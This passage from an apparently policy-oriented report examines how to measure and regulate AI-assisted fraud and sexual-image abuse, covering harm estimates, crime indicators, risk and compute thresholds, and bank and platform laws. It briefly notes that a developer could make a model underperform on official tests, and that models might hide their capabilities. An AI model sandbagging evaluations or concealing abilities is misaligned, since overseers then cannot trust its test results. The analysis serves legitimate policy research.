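Anterola and colleagues also calculate how strictly a company would have to limit access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives about 1.5%. Safeguards would therefore have to reduce criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with a public service. (The $1 billion comes from state laws that apply it to a single incident, so exceeding it in a year would not in itself meet the legal definition.)

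The 1.5% limit depends on how much cybercrime would cost without AI. If it would cost $100 billion a year, the limit is about 7%, and if it would cost $1 trillion, the limit is about 0.7%. The harm from an unrestricted public service exceeds $1 billion on any of these baselines. With the central baseline, it would fall below $1 billion only if the extra attempts were about a seventieth of what Anterola and colleagues assumed, for example 0.3% more password phishing instead of 20%.

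They also estimate the added harm under other release conditions. Releasing downloadable weights would double it to $135.8 billion, offering a public service with safety filters would reduce it to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted users would reduce it to $0.3 billion. These results depend on guesses about how well safeguards work. To replace the guesses, auditors would have to measure how often identity checks accept an impostor, how often jailbreaks succeed and how many accounts thieves take over.

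### Signs of change in criminal markets

Researchers could replace some of the assumptions in these models with observations. Police, companies and people who study criminal forums already hold much of the data, though each source can be misleading.

A rise in attempts per offender would be the most direct sign of automation. AI companies could count the targets that each banned account tried to deceive, and police could do the same with messages on seized computers. Both would need a fixed definition of an attempt, because one phishing campaign may reach thousands of people. An offender who spreads the work over many accounts would also look like several less active offenders.

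Outside researchers can try to group messages into campaigns. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) used Reddit posts to study mobile messaging scams and found that more than 95% were similar in meaning but not in sentence structure. A search for repeated wording would therefore miss many related messages. Grouping them by meaning would work better, but it could combine messages from separate gangs that had copied the same story.

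Police and courts could measure the arrival of low-skill entrants by tracking how many people charged with fraud have no criminal record. But some people caught for the first time may have been offending for years. Careless beginners are probably easier to catch than professionals, and offenders abroad may never appear in the records. Cases also take so long that the figures would reflect the tools in use a few years earlier. Asking convicted offenders when they started and which tools they used would help with some of these problems.

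The prices of criminal tools could show whether crime is becoming easier to commit. Security companies and forum researchers can see what sellers charge. In examples collected by Murray and colleagues, software that hides malware from antivirus programs rents for $50 to $250 a month, and a way to exploit a software flaw may cost $10,000 to $50,000. But a falling price can mean either that a tool has become cheaper to make or that fewer people want it. Researchers would need sales figures to tell the difference, whereas forums mostly show asking prices.

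The price must also be for something that limits how much crime gangs can commit. Murray and colleagues concluded that software costs don't determine how many ransomware attacks a gang makes, because the slow part is the work inside the victim's network. For fraud, the fee that money mules charge may be more useful. If AI led to many more successful deceptions, gangs would compete for mules and the fee should rise. The fee would also rise if police arrested more mules, so researchers would also need to know how many mule accounts banks had closed.

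Email security companies can estimate how many scam messages AI wrote. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks ran detection software on malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They used emails from before ChatGPT to check how often the software mistook human writing for AI. By April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages. That year, victims mentioned AI in only about 0.5% of their business email compromise complaints to the FBI. The 14% and 0.5% figures cover different groups of messages, but the gap supports the FBI's view that victims often don't notice AI.

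A high share of AI-written spam doesn't mean spammers are sending more. They might send a million emails a day both before and after adopting AI, even if AI now writes half of them. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to fix typos and grammar, without changing their strategies. The share can also be wrong if detectors fall behind new models, and it leaves out emails that got past Barracuda's filters.

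Police and prosecutors know how many victims they have identified in each case. If AI lets one person run more conversations, the number of victims per case should rise. Cases like the network in Zambia with 60,000 victims would distort an average, so the median would be a better guide. Even the median could change if investigators stopped looking for victims once they had enough evidence to convict.

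Spending on defence reflects some of the cost of failed attempts, which is k in the earlier formula. Banks and other companies have these figures. But spending may also rise because of a new regulation or a frightening news story, and it may fall because AI has made defence cheaper. Combining it with the number of attacks that filters block would make it easier to interpret.

### Weighting crimes by severity

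None of these indicators measures how much each crime hurts the victim. Financial loss is a poor measure for sexualised deepfakes, which may cost the victim no money. Counting crimes is also a poor measure, because it gives a bicycle theft the same weight as a murder.

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which the criminologist Lawrence Sherman and colleagues developed, gives more weight to serious crimes. Each crime's weight is the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines in England and Wales set as the starting point for a first-time offender. Murder has a starting point of 15 years, so it counts as 5,475 days.

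Suppose, with invented weights, that a small fraud counts as 10 days and the sexual extortion of a child as 500.

| | Frauds | Extortion cases | Total crimes | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 150,000 days |
| Year 2 | 11,000 | 200 | 11,200 | 210,000 days |

The number of crimes rises by 11%, but the weighted harm rises by 40% because the more serious crime has doubled.

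The index excludes crimes that police find only by looking for them, because those counts depend on how hard police look. The same rule would have excluded Amazon's 1.1 million reports about training data from a count of AI-related abuse.

Prison sentences are an imperfect measure of harm because courts also consider how blameworthy the offender was. A new crime may not have a sentencing guideline yet. With a single weight for fraud, losing $50 would count as much as losing one's life savings, so an index for AI-assisted crime would need separate weights for different sizes of loss.

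### Comparing crime before and after a tool's release

Even a well-weighted total can't show whether AI caused a change. One way to investigate is to look for a break in the trend when a tool becomes available. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) did this for ChatGPT, using reports to two websites, one for internet addresses suspected of hacking, spam and similar activity, and one for cryptocurrency scams.

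They used a method called interrupted time series analysis, which fits this equation to the weekly number of reports:

reports = starting level + (trend × weeks) + jump + (change in trend × weeks since release)

The last two terms apply only after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If nothing changed on that date, both should be close to zero.

| | Suspicious internet addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
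|---|---|---|
| Total reports | 464 million | 281,115 |
| Trend before release, per week | +14,110 | +4 |
| Jump at release, in weekly reports | +1.12 million | +722 |
| Change in trend after release, per week | −16,670 (not statistically significant) | +10 |

The jumps are about 24% and 76% above the levels expected from earlier trends. The increase in cryptocurrency scams remained statistically significant when Luu and Samuel controlled for the price of Bitcoin.

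The paper presents its results as evidence that generative AI increased cybercrime, but its method can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other changes around the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, which could have created opportunities for scammers and made victims more likely to report them. The websites that collect the reports may also have gained users, which would produce more reports without any more crime.

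The timing also gives reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the jump in reports of suspicious addresses. Criminals would have needed time to find uses for it, so a gradual rise would be more convincing than an immediate jump, but the reports stopped growing after the jump. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also found no surge in phishing counts after the release.

Even a gradual rise can have more than one explanation. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* describes a sharp increase between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the victim to reply. ChatGPT became widely available in that period, but so did cheap phishing kits, which let people with few skills run small campaigns.

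Researchers could make a before-and-after study more credible by repeating the analysis with false dates. If they found a similar jump in June 2022, ChatGPT would be a poor explanation for the one in November. They could also compare a crime that AI should make easier with one that it shouldn't affect. Suppose monthly reports of online romance scams rose from 1,000 to 1,500 while reports of a comparable offline fraud rose from 1,000 to 1,200. If the two would otherwise have grown equally, AI would account for 300 of the 500 extra romance scam reports. That assumption is more plausible if both followed the same trend for several years beforehand.

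### Comparing places, languages and accounts

Measuring harm before and after a company restricts a tool can be as informative as measuring it around a release. For example, after X restricted image creation on Grok's public account, daily image counts from that account and from Grok's separate app would have shown how much of the fall was a real reduction and how much was users moving to the app. If the company later lifted the restriction and abuse rose again, the earlier fall would be less likely to be a coincidence.

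Researchers can also compare harm in places where people have different access to a tool. This works better when the offender and the victim live in the same area, as when pupils make fake nudes of their classmates. The roughly month-long block of ChatGPT that Italy's data protection authority brought about in 2023 would be a poor test for fraud, because people in other countries could still use ChatGPT to target Italians, and people in Italy could get around the block. Researchers would also have to check whether places restricted the tool because they already had more abuse, which could make the restriction look useless or even harmful.

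For fraud, language might be a better basis for comparison than geography. Models learned to write some languages fluently later than others. If scams in each language increased soon after models became fluent in it, a worldwide event such as the collapse of FTX couldn't easily explain the pattern. Researchers would need to decide when models became fluent in each language before looking at the crime data, so they couldn't pick the dates that gave the most striking result.

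AI companies could run the most reliable comparison themselves. When a company introduces a stricter identity check, it could apply the check to a random half of new accounts for the first few weeks, then compare how many accounts in each half it catches helping with fraud. Random assignment would make the two groups alike on average, so other events would affect them equally. Nobody would gain access they didn't already have. The company would not know whether the offenders it kept out had given up or switched to another model, so the result would apply only to misuse of its own service, not to crime as a whole.

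### Measures that would cover the whole formula

A small set of measures could cover the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success without a count of every crime.

| Measure | What it estimates | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Scam approaches that a fixed panel of people receive | N | A statistics agency, with phone and email companies |
| People who suffer a loss or other harm, from an annual survey | P, after dividing by the number of approaches | A statistics agency |
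| Financial loss and severity-weighted harm per victim, from the same survey | h | A statistics agency |
| AI use in a random sample of thoroughly investigated cases | AI's share of successful crimes | Police, with AI companies |

Suppose the average adult receives 100 scam approaches in a year and 1% of adults lose money. The chance of success per approach is 0.01%. If approaches rise to 150 the next year and 1.2% of adults lose money, the chance of success has fallen to 0.008%, but there are 20% more victims. A survey of victims alone would show the increase but not that volume caused it. The panel could also estimate k by recording the time and money people spend dealing with failed attempts.

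A statistics agency would need to survey about 43,000 people each year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2%. The panel could be much smaller because almost everyone receives scam messages. Businesses would need a separate survey, since their losses are larger and they face different attacks.

The investigated sample could be smaller still. If offenders used AI in 30% of crimes, investigators could estimate that share to within about five percentage points from 400 cases, but they would need access to offenders' devices or AI companies' records to tell when AI had been used. Researchers would still need to compare languages, places or randomly chosen accounts to estimate how many of those crimes would not have happened without AI.

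## How policy thresholds would need to change

Better measurements of volume would matter only if somebody were required to act on them. Under current rules, a company mostly has to act when a model reaches a certain level of ability or could contribute to an enormous loss in one event. Governments and companies could change what they count, when they count it and which models they include, but every change has drawbacks.

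### Counting a year of harm instead of one incident

California and New York set their financial limit at $1 billion in a single incident. The simplest reform, applying that limit to a whole year, would catch far too much. Business email compromise cost the victims who complained to the FBI $3.05 billion in 2025, so email itself would exceed the limit. An annual limit would have to be much higher and count only the harm that AI adds.

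A regulator could set the limit as a share of existing crime, such as 5% of the annual cost of cybercrime. GovAI's central estimate of that cost is $500 billion, which would put the limit at $25 billion. But GovAI's interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the limit could be anywhere from $5 billion to $50 billion. If investigators established that a model had added $20 billion in losses, they still couldn't tell whether it had exceeded the limit.

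Uncertainty about the baseline matters less if analysts also estimate the added harm as a share of the harm from existing crime. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the estimated harm from offering Mythos Preview as an unrestricted public service is $13.6 billion, $67.9 billion or $135.8 billion, depending on which of GovAI's baseline figures is right. Each is about 13.6% of its baseline, so the model would exceed a 5% threshold in all three cases. That share depends on how many extra attempts AI causes, which nobody has measured well either.

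A percentage limit also allows more harm as crime grows. If cybercrime rose to $700 billion for unrelated reasons, the 5% limit would rise from $25 billion to $35 billion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends expressing added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase adds far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks. A regulator could use the percentage once to set a dollar limit, then change that limit only after a public review.

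Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might fit companies' yearly planning, but point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years. An annual limit should therefore supplement the single-incident limit.

### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Nobody can predict a new model's added harm precisely enough to base a release decision on that estimate alone. Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use such estimates anyway. They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

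"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A company can test a model's capabilities more reliably than it can estimate risk, but it needs a risk estimate to decide in a principled way how much capability is too much.

Suppose a regulator will accept $500 million a year in added fraud from one model (the numbers here are invented). Analysts expect 100 million extra fraud attempts a year if the model is free and public, with an average loss of $1,000 per success. Losses would reach the limit at 500,000 successes, or 0.5% of attempts, so the model's developer could set its capability threshold at a 0.5% success rate in a controlled test. If the developer planned to check users' identities and expected only 10 million extra attempts, the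 threshold would be 5%.

This method can loosen a threshold as well as tighten it. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was. They warned that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, because offenders may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences.

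A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step, so that no one person controls the result. In the fraud example, police analysts could estimate the number of attempts while an independent laboratory measured the success rate. Even then, Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates only to inform a decision, not to determine it.

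The common cyber threshold that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes shows why it matters how a test is linked to harm. It would require extra safeguards once a model's success rate on a simulated 32-step network attack was statistically above zero. Under the paper's statistical method, a single success is enough. In April 2026, the rule would have applied to both OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten tries, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six. Only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold at the time, so a common rule would have been an improvement.

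But in the same paper's harm calculation, a model that failed every attempt would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, almost all through low-skill crime, and the proposed threshold would not apply to it. A threshold based on expected harm would need a second test, on a task like phishing or invoice fraud.

### Different thresholds for different kinds of access

In the invented fraud example, identity checks raised the acceptable success rate tenfold. A rule could account for this by setting a separate threshold for each release condition.

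*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* breaks the effect of a release condition into parts an auditor could measure. Suppose half of would-be scammers can get an account, safeguards leave the model 80% as useful to them, rate limits cut their attempts to a quarter, and monitoring misses half of what remains. The resulting harm is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5% of the harm from unrestricted access. If stolen accounts add another 1%, the total is 6%.

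The same paper assumes that vetting users would reduce harm from low-skill criminals to 0.1% of its unrestricted level, but harm from state-level attackers only to 9%, because a government can more easily pose as a legitimate customer. These figures are guesses, but it is plausible that identity checks would work best against the people who would add most to the volume of misuse.

Stricter thresholds for downloadable weights would be more controversial, because researchers and small firms value models they can inspect, modify and run privately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tries to limit the burden by matching checks to a model's ability. Downloadable models that surpass the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, while those well below that level would get simpler tests and rely partly on self-governance by the community and industry.

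Testing more capable models more intensively makes sense for advanced hacking. It works badly for fraud, where a model far behind the frontier may already be good enough, because some of the models most useful to scammers would get the lightest checks. A better rule would set the intensity of testing separately for each crime.

Testing would also have to come before release, because a developer can't effectively withdraw downloadable weights afterwards, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses. Websites that host the weights can still reduce access, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that removing a model from popular sites can be enough to stop many casual offenders, although determined ones will find a copy.

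### Acting on misuse after release

OpenAI's framework leaves out harms that build up slowly enough for someone to respond. This is reasonable if someone is obliged to respond. A post-release trigger would create that obligation by stating in advance how much observed misuse requires a company to tighten its safeguards, and how quickly it must do so.

California's SB 53 has no such trigger, even for catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that a company can find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it has already released and have no duty under the law to reduce it.

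The Grok episode suggests how a trigger could work. Grok's public account posted about 14 times as many images in the nine days after Musk's post as in the nine days before. A rule requiring xAI to check a random sample of images whenever daily volume reached five times its usual level would probably have led the company to discover the sexualised images within days. A second rule could have required xAI to suspend the feature if more than a set share of the sample showed real people in sexual poses.

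Triggers based on how much misuse a company finds could penalize the companies that look hardest for it. Suppose one company investigates 1% of its accounts and finds 100 scammers, while another of the same size investigates 10% and finds 800. If both chose the accounts at random, the first company probably has about 10,000 scammers and the second about 8,000. The trigger would apply to the second company even though the first probably has more scammers. Regulators would therefore need to specify how companies choose which accounts to investigate, and have auditors check the results.

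Thresholds that account for volume and access would need data that few companies now publish. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides this data into three kinds: where organisations use a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what harm follows. Most sharing of this data is voluntary and in incompatible formats, and detailed records of conversations raise privacy problems. A regulator could ask for audited totals instead of the conversations.

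### Testing for fraud and sexual-image abuse

Companies could add both crimes to the subjects they test before release. For fraud, testing the text alone wouldn't be enough. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) notes that a telephone scam script may look very similar to an ordinary telemarketing script, so a filter for harmful language may miss it. Companies would also learn little about a model's effect on crime from a high score on a persuasion test.

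A more useful test would cover the whole product. Evaluators could measure how many simulated victims one person can handle in an hour, what each conversation costs, and whether the company's monitoring detects the activity. These results depend on rate limits and safeguards as well as the model's ability, so the company could improve them without making the model worse at writing.

Generating a sexual image of a child can be a crime even when the purpose is to test whether a model will comply. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run such tests. For sexual images of adults, testers can use photos of consenting volunteers.

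A framework can cover more kinds of harm without weakening, because a threshold doesn't have to stop a release. A lower threshold could require only monitoring, rate limits and proof that the product refuses to edit photos of strangers to make them appear nude.

OpenAI's framework already has a list, called "Research Categories", for abilities that don't meet its five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The company is developing better tests for these abilities and studying how the harm might happen. The list includes a model's ability to work independently for long periods and to hide what it can do. OpenAI could add large-scale fraud to this list without delaying any model, and would then have better evidence for deciding whether to set a threshold.

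### When ten small increases add up

All of these changes could still fail if each company assessed only its own model. Suppose a rule applies to any model that adds more than $1 billion in harm a year, and ten models each add $0.5 billion. The rule would apply to none of them, even though together they add $5 billion a year.

Whether an evaluator notices harms from volume and access depends partly on the baseline for marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what is already available. A fixed baseline stays at a chosen date or state of technology. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, though its cyber thresholds specify no baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk when nobody uses language models as its baseline. A moving baseline includes the AI models already released, so it rises with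 each new one.

The ten models could produce their harm in different ways, and the choice of baseline has a different effect in each case.

| How the ten models are related | Tenth model's harm, fixed baseline | Tenth model's harm, moving baseline | Total harm from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each improves on the last, and offenders switch to it | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| They are equally capable rivals, used by different offenders | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
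| They are equally capable rivals, used by the same offenders | $0.5 billion | $0 | $0.5 billion |

A fixed baseline works well for successive improvements, because an evaluator who compares the tenth model with a world without AI sees the whole $5 billion. With a moving baseline, each step looks small. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model may then seem safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. It also finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

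But a fixed baseline doesn't solve the problem when rivals attract different offenders. Each of ten companies can truthfully report that its model alone adds $0.5 billion. Someone has to add up the figures, without counting the same crime ten times if the companies all serve the same offenders.

Companies have a reasonable argument for the moving baseline. If offenders can get the same help elsewhere, a company that restricts its own model may inconvenience its customers without preventing any crime. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), at least six developers' safety policies allowed for some comparison with competitors' models by October 2025. OpenAI's policy, for instance, lets it relax safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that overall risk wouldn't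 rise meaningfully, must announce the change, and must remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that this could apply even to a model at OpenAI's highest risk level.

Williams and colleagues explain that the argument holds only if offenders know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The Grok episode casts doubt on the first two conditions. Nudify apps had existed for years, but abuse surged once people could make the images inside a social network they already used. The third condition could also fail, since an offender could use one model to research victims and another to imitate a voice.

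A moving baseline helps predict what one company's restriction would achieve, while a fixed baseline helps determine whether total risk has become unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends setting a stable level of tolerable risk before making marginal comparisons, so that small increases can't accumulate indefinitely.

If companies share a limit, regulators must decide who has to act when the total crosses it. Blocking the next model would penalise a newcomer for harm caused mostly by established companies. Regulators could divide the limit, so that ten models would have to average less than $100 million each to stay below $1 billion, but the shares would shrink whenever another company entered the market. It would be more practical to require every company above a certain size to strengthen its safeguards when the total crosses the limit.

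Courts already deal with similar problems. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, though exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all the owners liable anyway. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies might face similar liability if several models contributed to fake intimate images of the same person.

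### Why compute thresholds miss small models

Some laws apply to models based on the amount of computing used to train them. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, while California's law covers models above 10^26. Koessler and colleagues consider compute useful as a first filter, because regulators can measure it early and larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. They advise against using it to decide whether a model is safe.

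The training-compute thresholds are also set too high to catch models that help with ordinary fraud. In the AI Security Institute's study, the model that gave the most usable criminal advice under the more productive prompts was an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights). Meta trained the original on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, puts its training compute at about 7 × 10^23 operations, which is a fourteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's.

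In January 2026, Puri found from data on more than 5,000 downloadable models that the model size needed to reach a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated how much computing an offender would need to reproduce past cases of disinformation, business email fraud, voice cloning and sexual extortion using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Even for the highest estimates, ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for thousands of dollars, would have been enough.

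These simulations measured whether a computer could generate enough text, images and audio, not whether anyone would believe them. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns. But some evidence suggests they can, including a study in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group.

Lowering the limits on computing enough to stop these campaigns would cause enormous collateral damage. Puri found that ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation systems needed more computing than any of the simulated campaigns. With the computing used in one typical biomedical experiment, an offender could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. (Puri's comparison bears most directly on restrictions on chips. A lower training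 threshold would instead bring a very large number of small developers under the law.)

Even for the most advanced models, a fixed computing threshold goes out of date. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that the computing needed for a given level of ability often halves every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with an eighth as many four years later, and California's threshold would not cover the new model.

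Testing every small model for dangerous abilities isn't a complete answer either. There are thousands of them, and Puri notes that a dishonest developer could make a model perform badly on the official tests. For crimes that need only a small model, regulators may have to focus on how people use it.

### The case for keeping frontier rules narrow

Many people who take fraud seriously would still keep it out of rules for the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says company frameworks focus on a narrow group of severe and irreversible risks, while developers handle other risks through broader policies. This division, like OpenAI's high bar for severity, reserves staff time for the rarest and worst dangers.

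Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, adds that California's narrow law leaves developers room to experiment and gives the state information it can use to improve the rules. It also praises the law for addressing "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". That reasoning supports including fraud more than excluding it, since fraud already costs people billions of dollars a year.

The best reason for a narrow framework is that other institutions are better placed to stop most fraud. A bank can see the money move, a telephone company can block calls from falsified numbers, and a social network can remove a fake profile. They don't have to prove that the offender used AI, and their measures work just as well against someone using a downloaded model. They can also target resources that several gangs share. A bank that closes a money mule's account may prevent theft by every gang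 that uses the account, whereas an AI company that bans one of those gangs may only send it to a competitor.

Koessler and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that limits on developers may be especially justified when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no business between the developer and the victim could be held accountable. A biological attack fits that description much better than a bank transfer scam.

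But the division of labour fails when no other institution can act, for example because an image never leaves a private group or because the AI developer also runs the social network, as with Grok. Banks and police also can't see how offenders use a hosted model, so developers should tell them what they find, even if they stay outside the main effort against fraud.

### Laws aimed at platforms, tools and banks

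Several governments already regulate these harms without using a capability threshold. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The law applies whether the offender used the latest model or Photoshop. It can limit how far an image spreads, but not if the victim never discovers it. The removal duty is also too recent to show whether fewer people are making these images.

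Britain has gone further by targeting the making of the image. A 2025 law made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In December 2025, the government announced that it would also ban nudification tools, which would let police pursue a supplier instead of thousands of individual users. In the EU, a 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed amending the AI Act to ban AI systems that make such images.

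A ban on tools suits an app built to undress people, but it is harder to apply to a general image editor that can also be used that way. For those editors, lawmakers can ask whether the supplier took reasonable steps to prevent that use. There isn't yet good evidence of how much these bans reduce abuse. Regulatory pressure may have contributed to the fall in Grok's public images, but nobody has separated its effect from the effect of X's own restrictions.

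Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms in Britain have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. This gives the recipient's bank, which previously had little to lose from accounts used to move stolen money, a financial reason to find and close them.

Figures from UK Finance, the banking industry's association, are mixed. The number of these scams fell by 20% in 2024, but the new rule applied for less than three months of that year, so it can't have caused most of the fall. In the first half of 2025, cases were 8% lower than a year earlier but losses were 12% higher, so the average loss per case rose by about 22%. Banks may have stopped many small scams, or fraudsters may have turned to richer victims.

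Reimbursement also moves losses from victims to banks without necessarily reducing them, and it might make some customers less careful. It doesn't cover international transfers or cryptocurrency payments, which fraudsters can ask for instead. Still, every successful scam adds to the bank's costs, which gives it a reason to care about volume that a single-incident limit doesn't.

### What restrictions cost legitimate users

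A fraud filter can block many honest people because so few users are scammers. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100,000 are scammers. A filter that catches 90% of the scammers and blocks 1% of everyone else would stop 90,000 scammers and 999,000 legitimate users, or about 11 legitimate users for every scammer.

Restrictions can also weaken defences. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, argues that companies in a country without access to advanced models lose both productivity and tools for protecting themselves against a growing threat. Banks use AI to detect fraud, and software companies use it to find flaws in their products. A small bank that fails a strict access test could end up worse equipped than a criminal using a stolen account.

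Regulators in other industries have ways to weigh harms against benefits, but Koessler and colleagues doubt that these methods transfer easily to AI. Maritime regulators, for example, looked to aviation to decide how much benefit must accompany each expected death, and estimated that benefit from company revenue. Revenue would leave out much of AI's value, such as scientific discoveries that anyone can use.

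An alternative is the British principle that a company must reduce a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For sexualised deepfakes of strangers, this would justify a strict rule, because refusing to undress people in photos would barely affect legitimate users. For fraud, it would favour limits on scale over limits on ability. A company could let anyone write a persuasive letter or translate a message into Portuguese, but require a business to identify itself before using the model to hold thousands of conversations at once. This requirement would quickly affect scammers who depend on volume without most other people noticing it.
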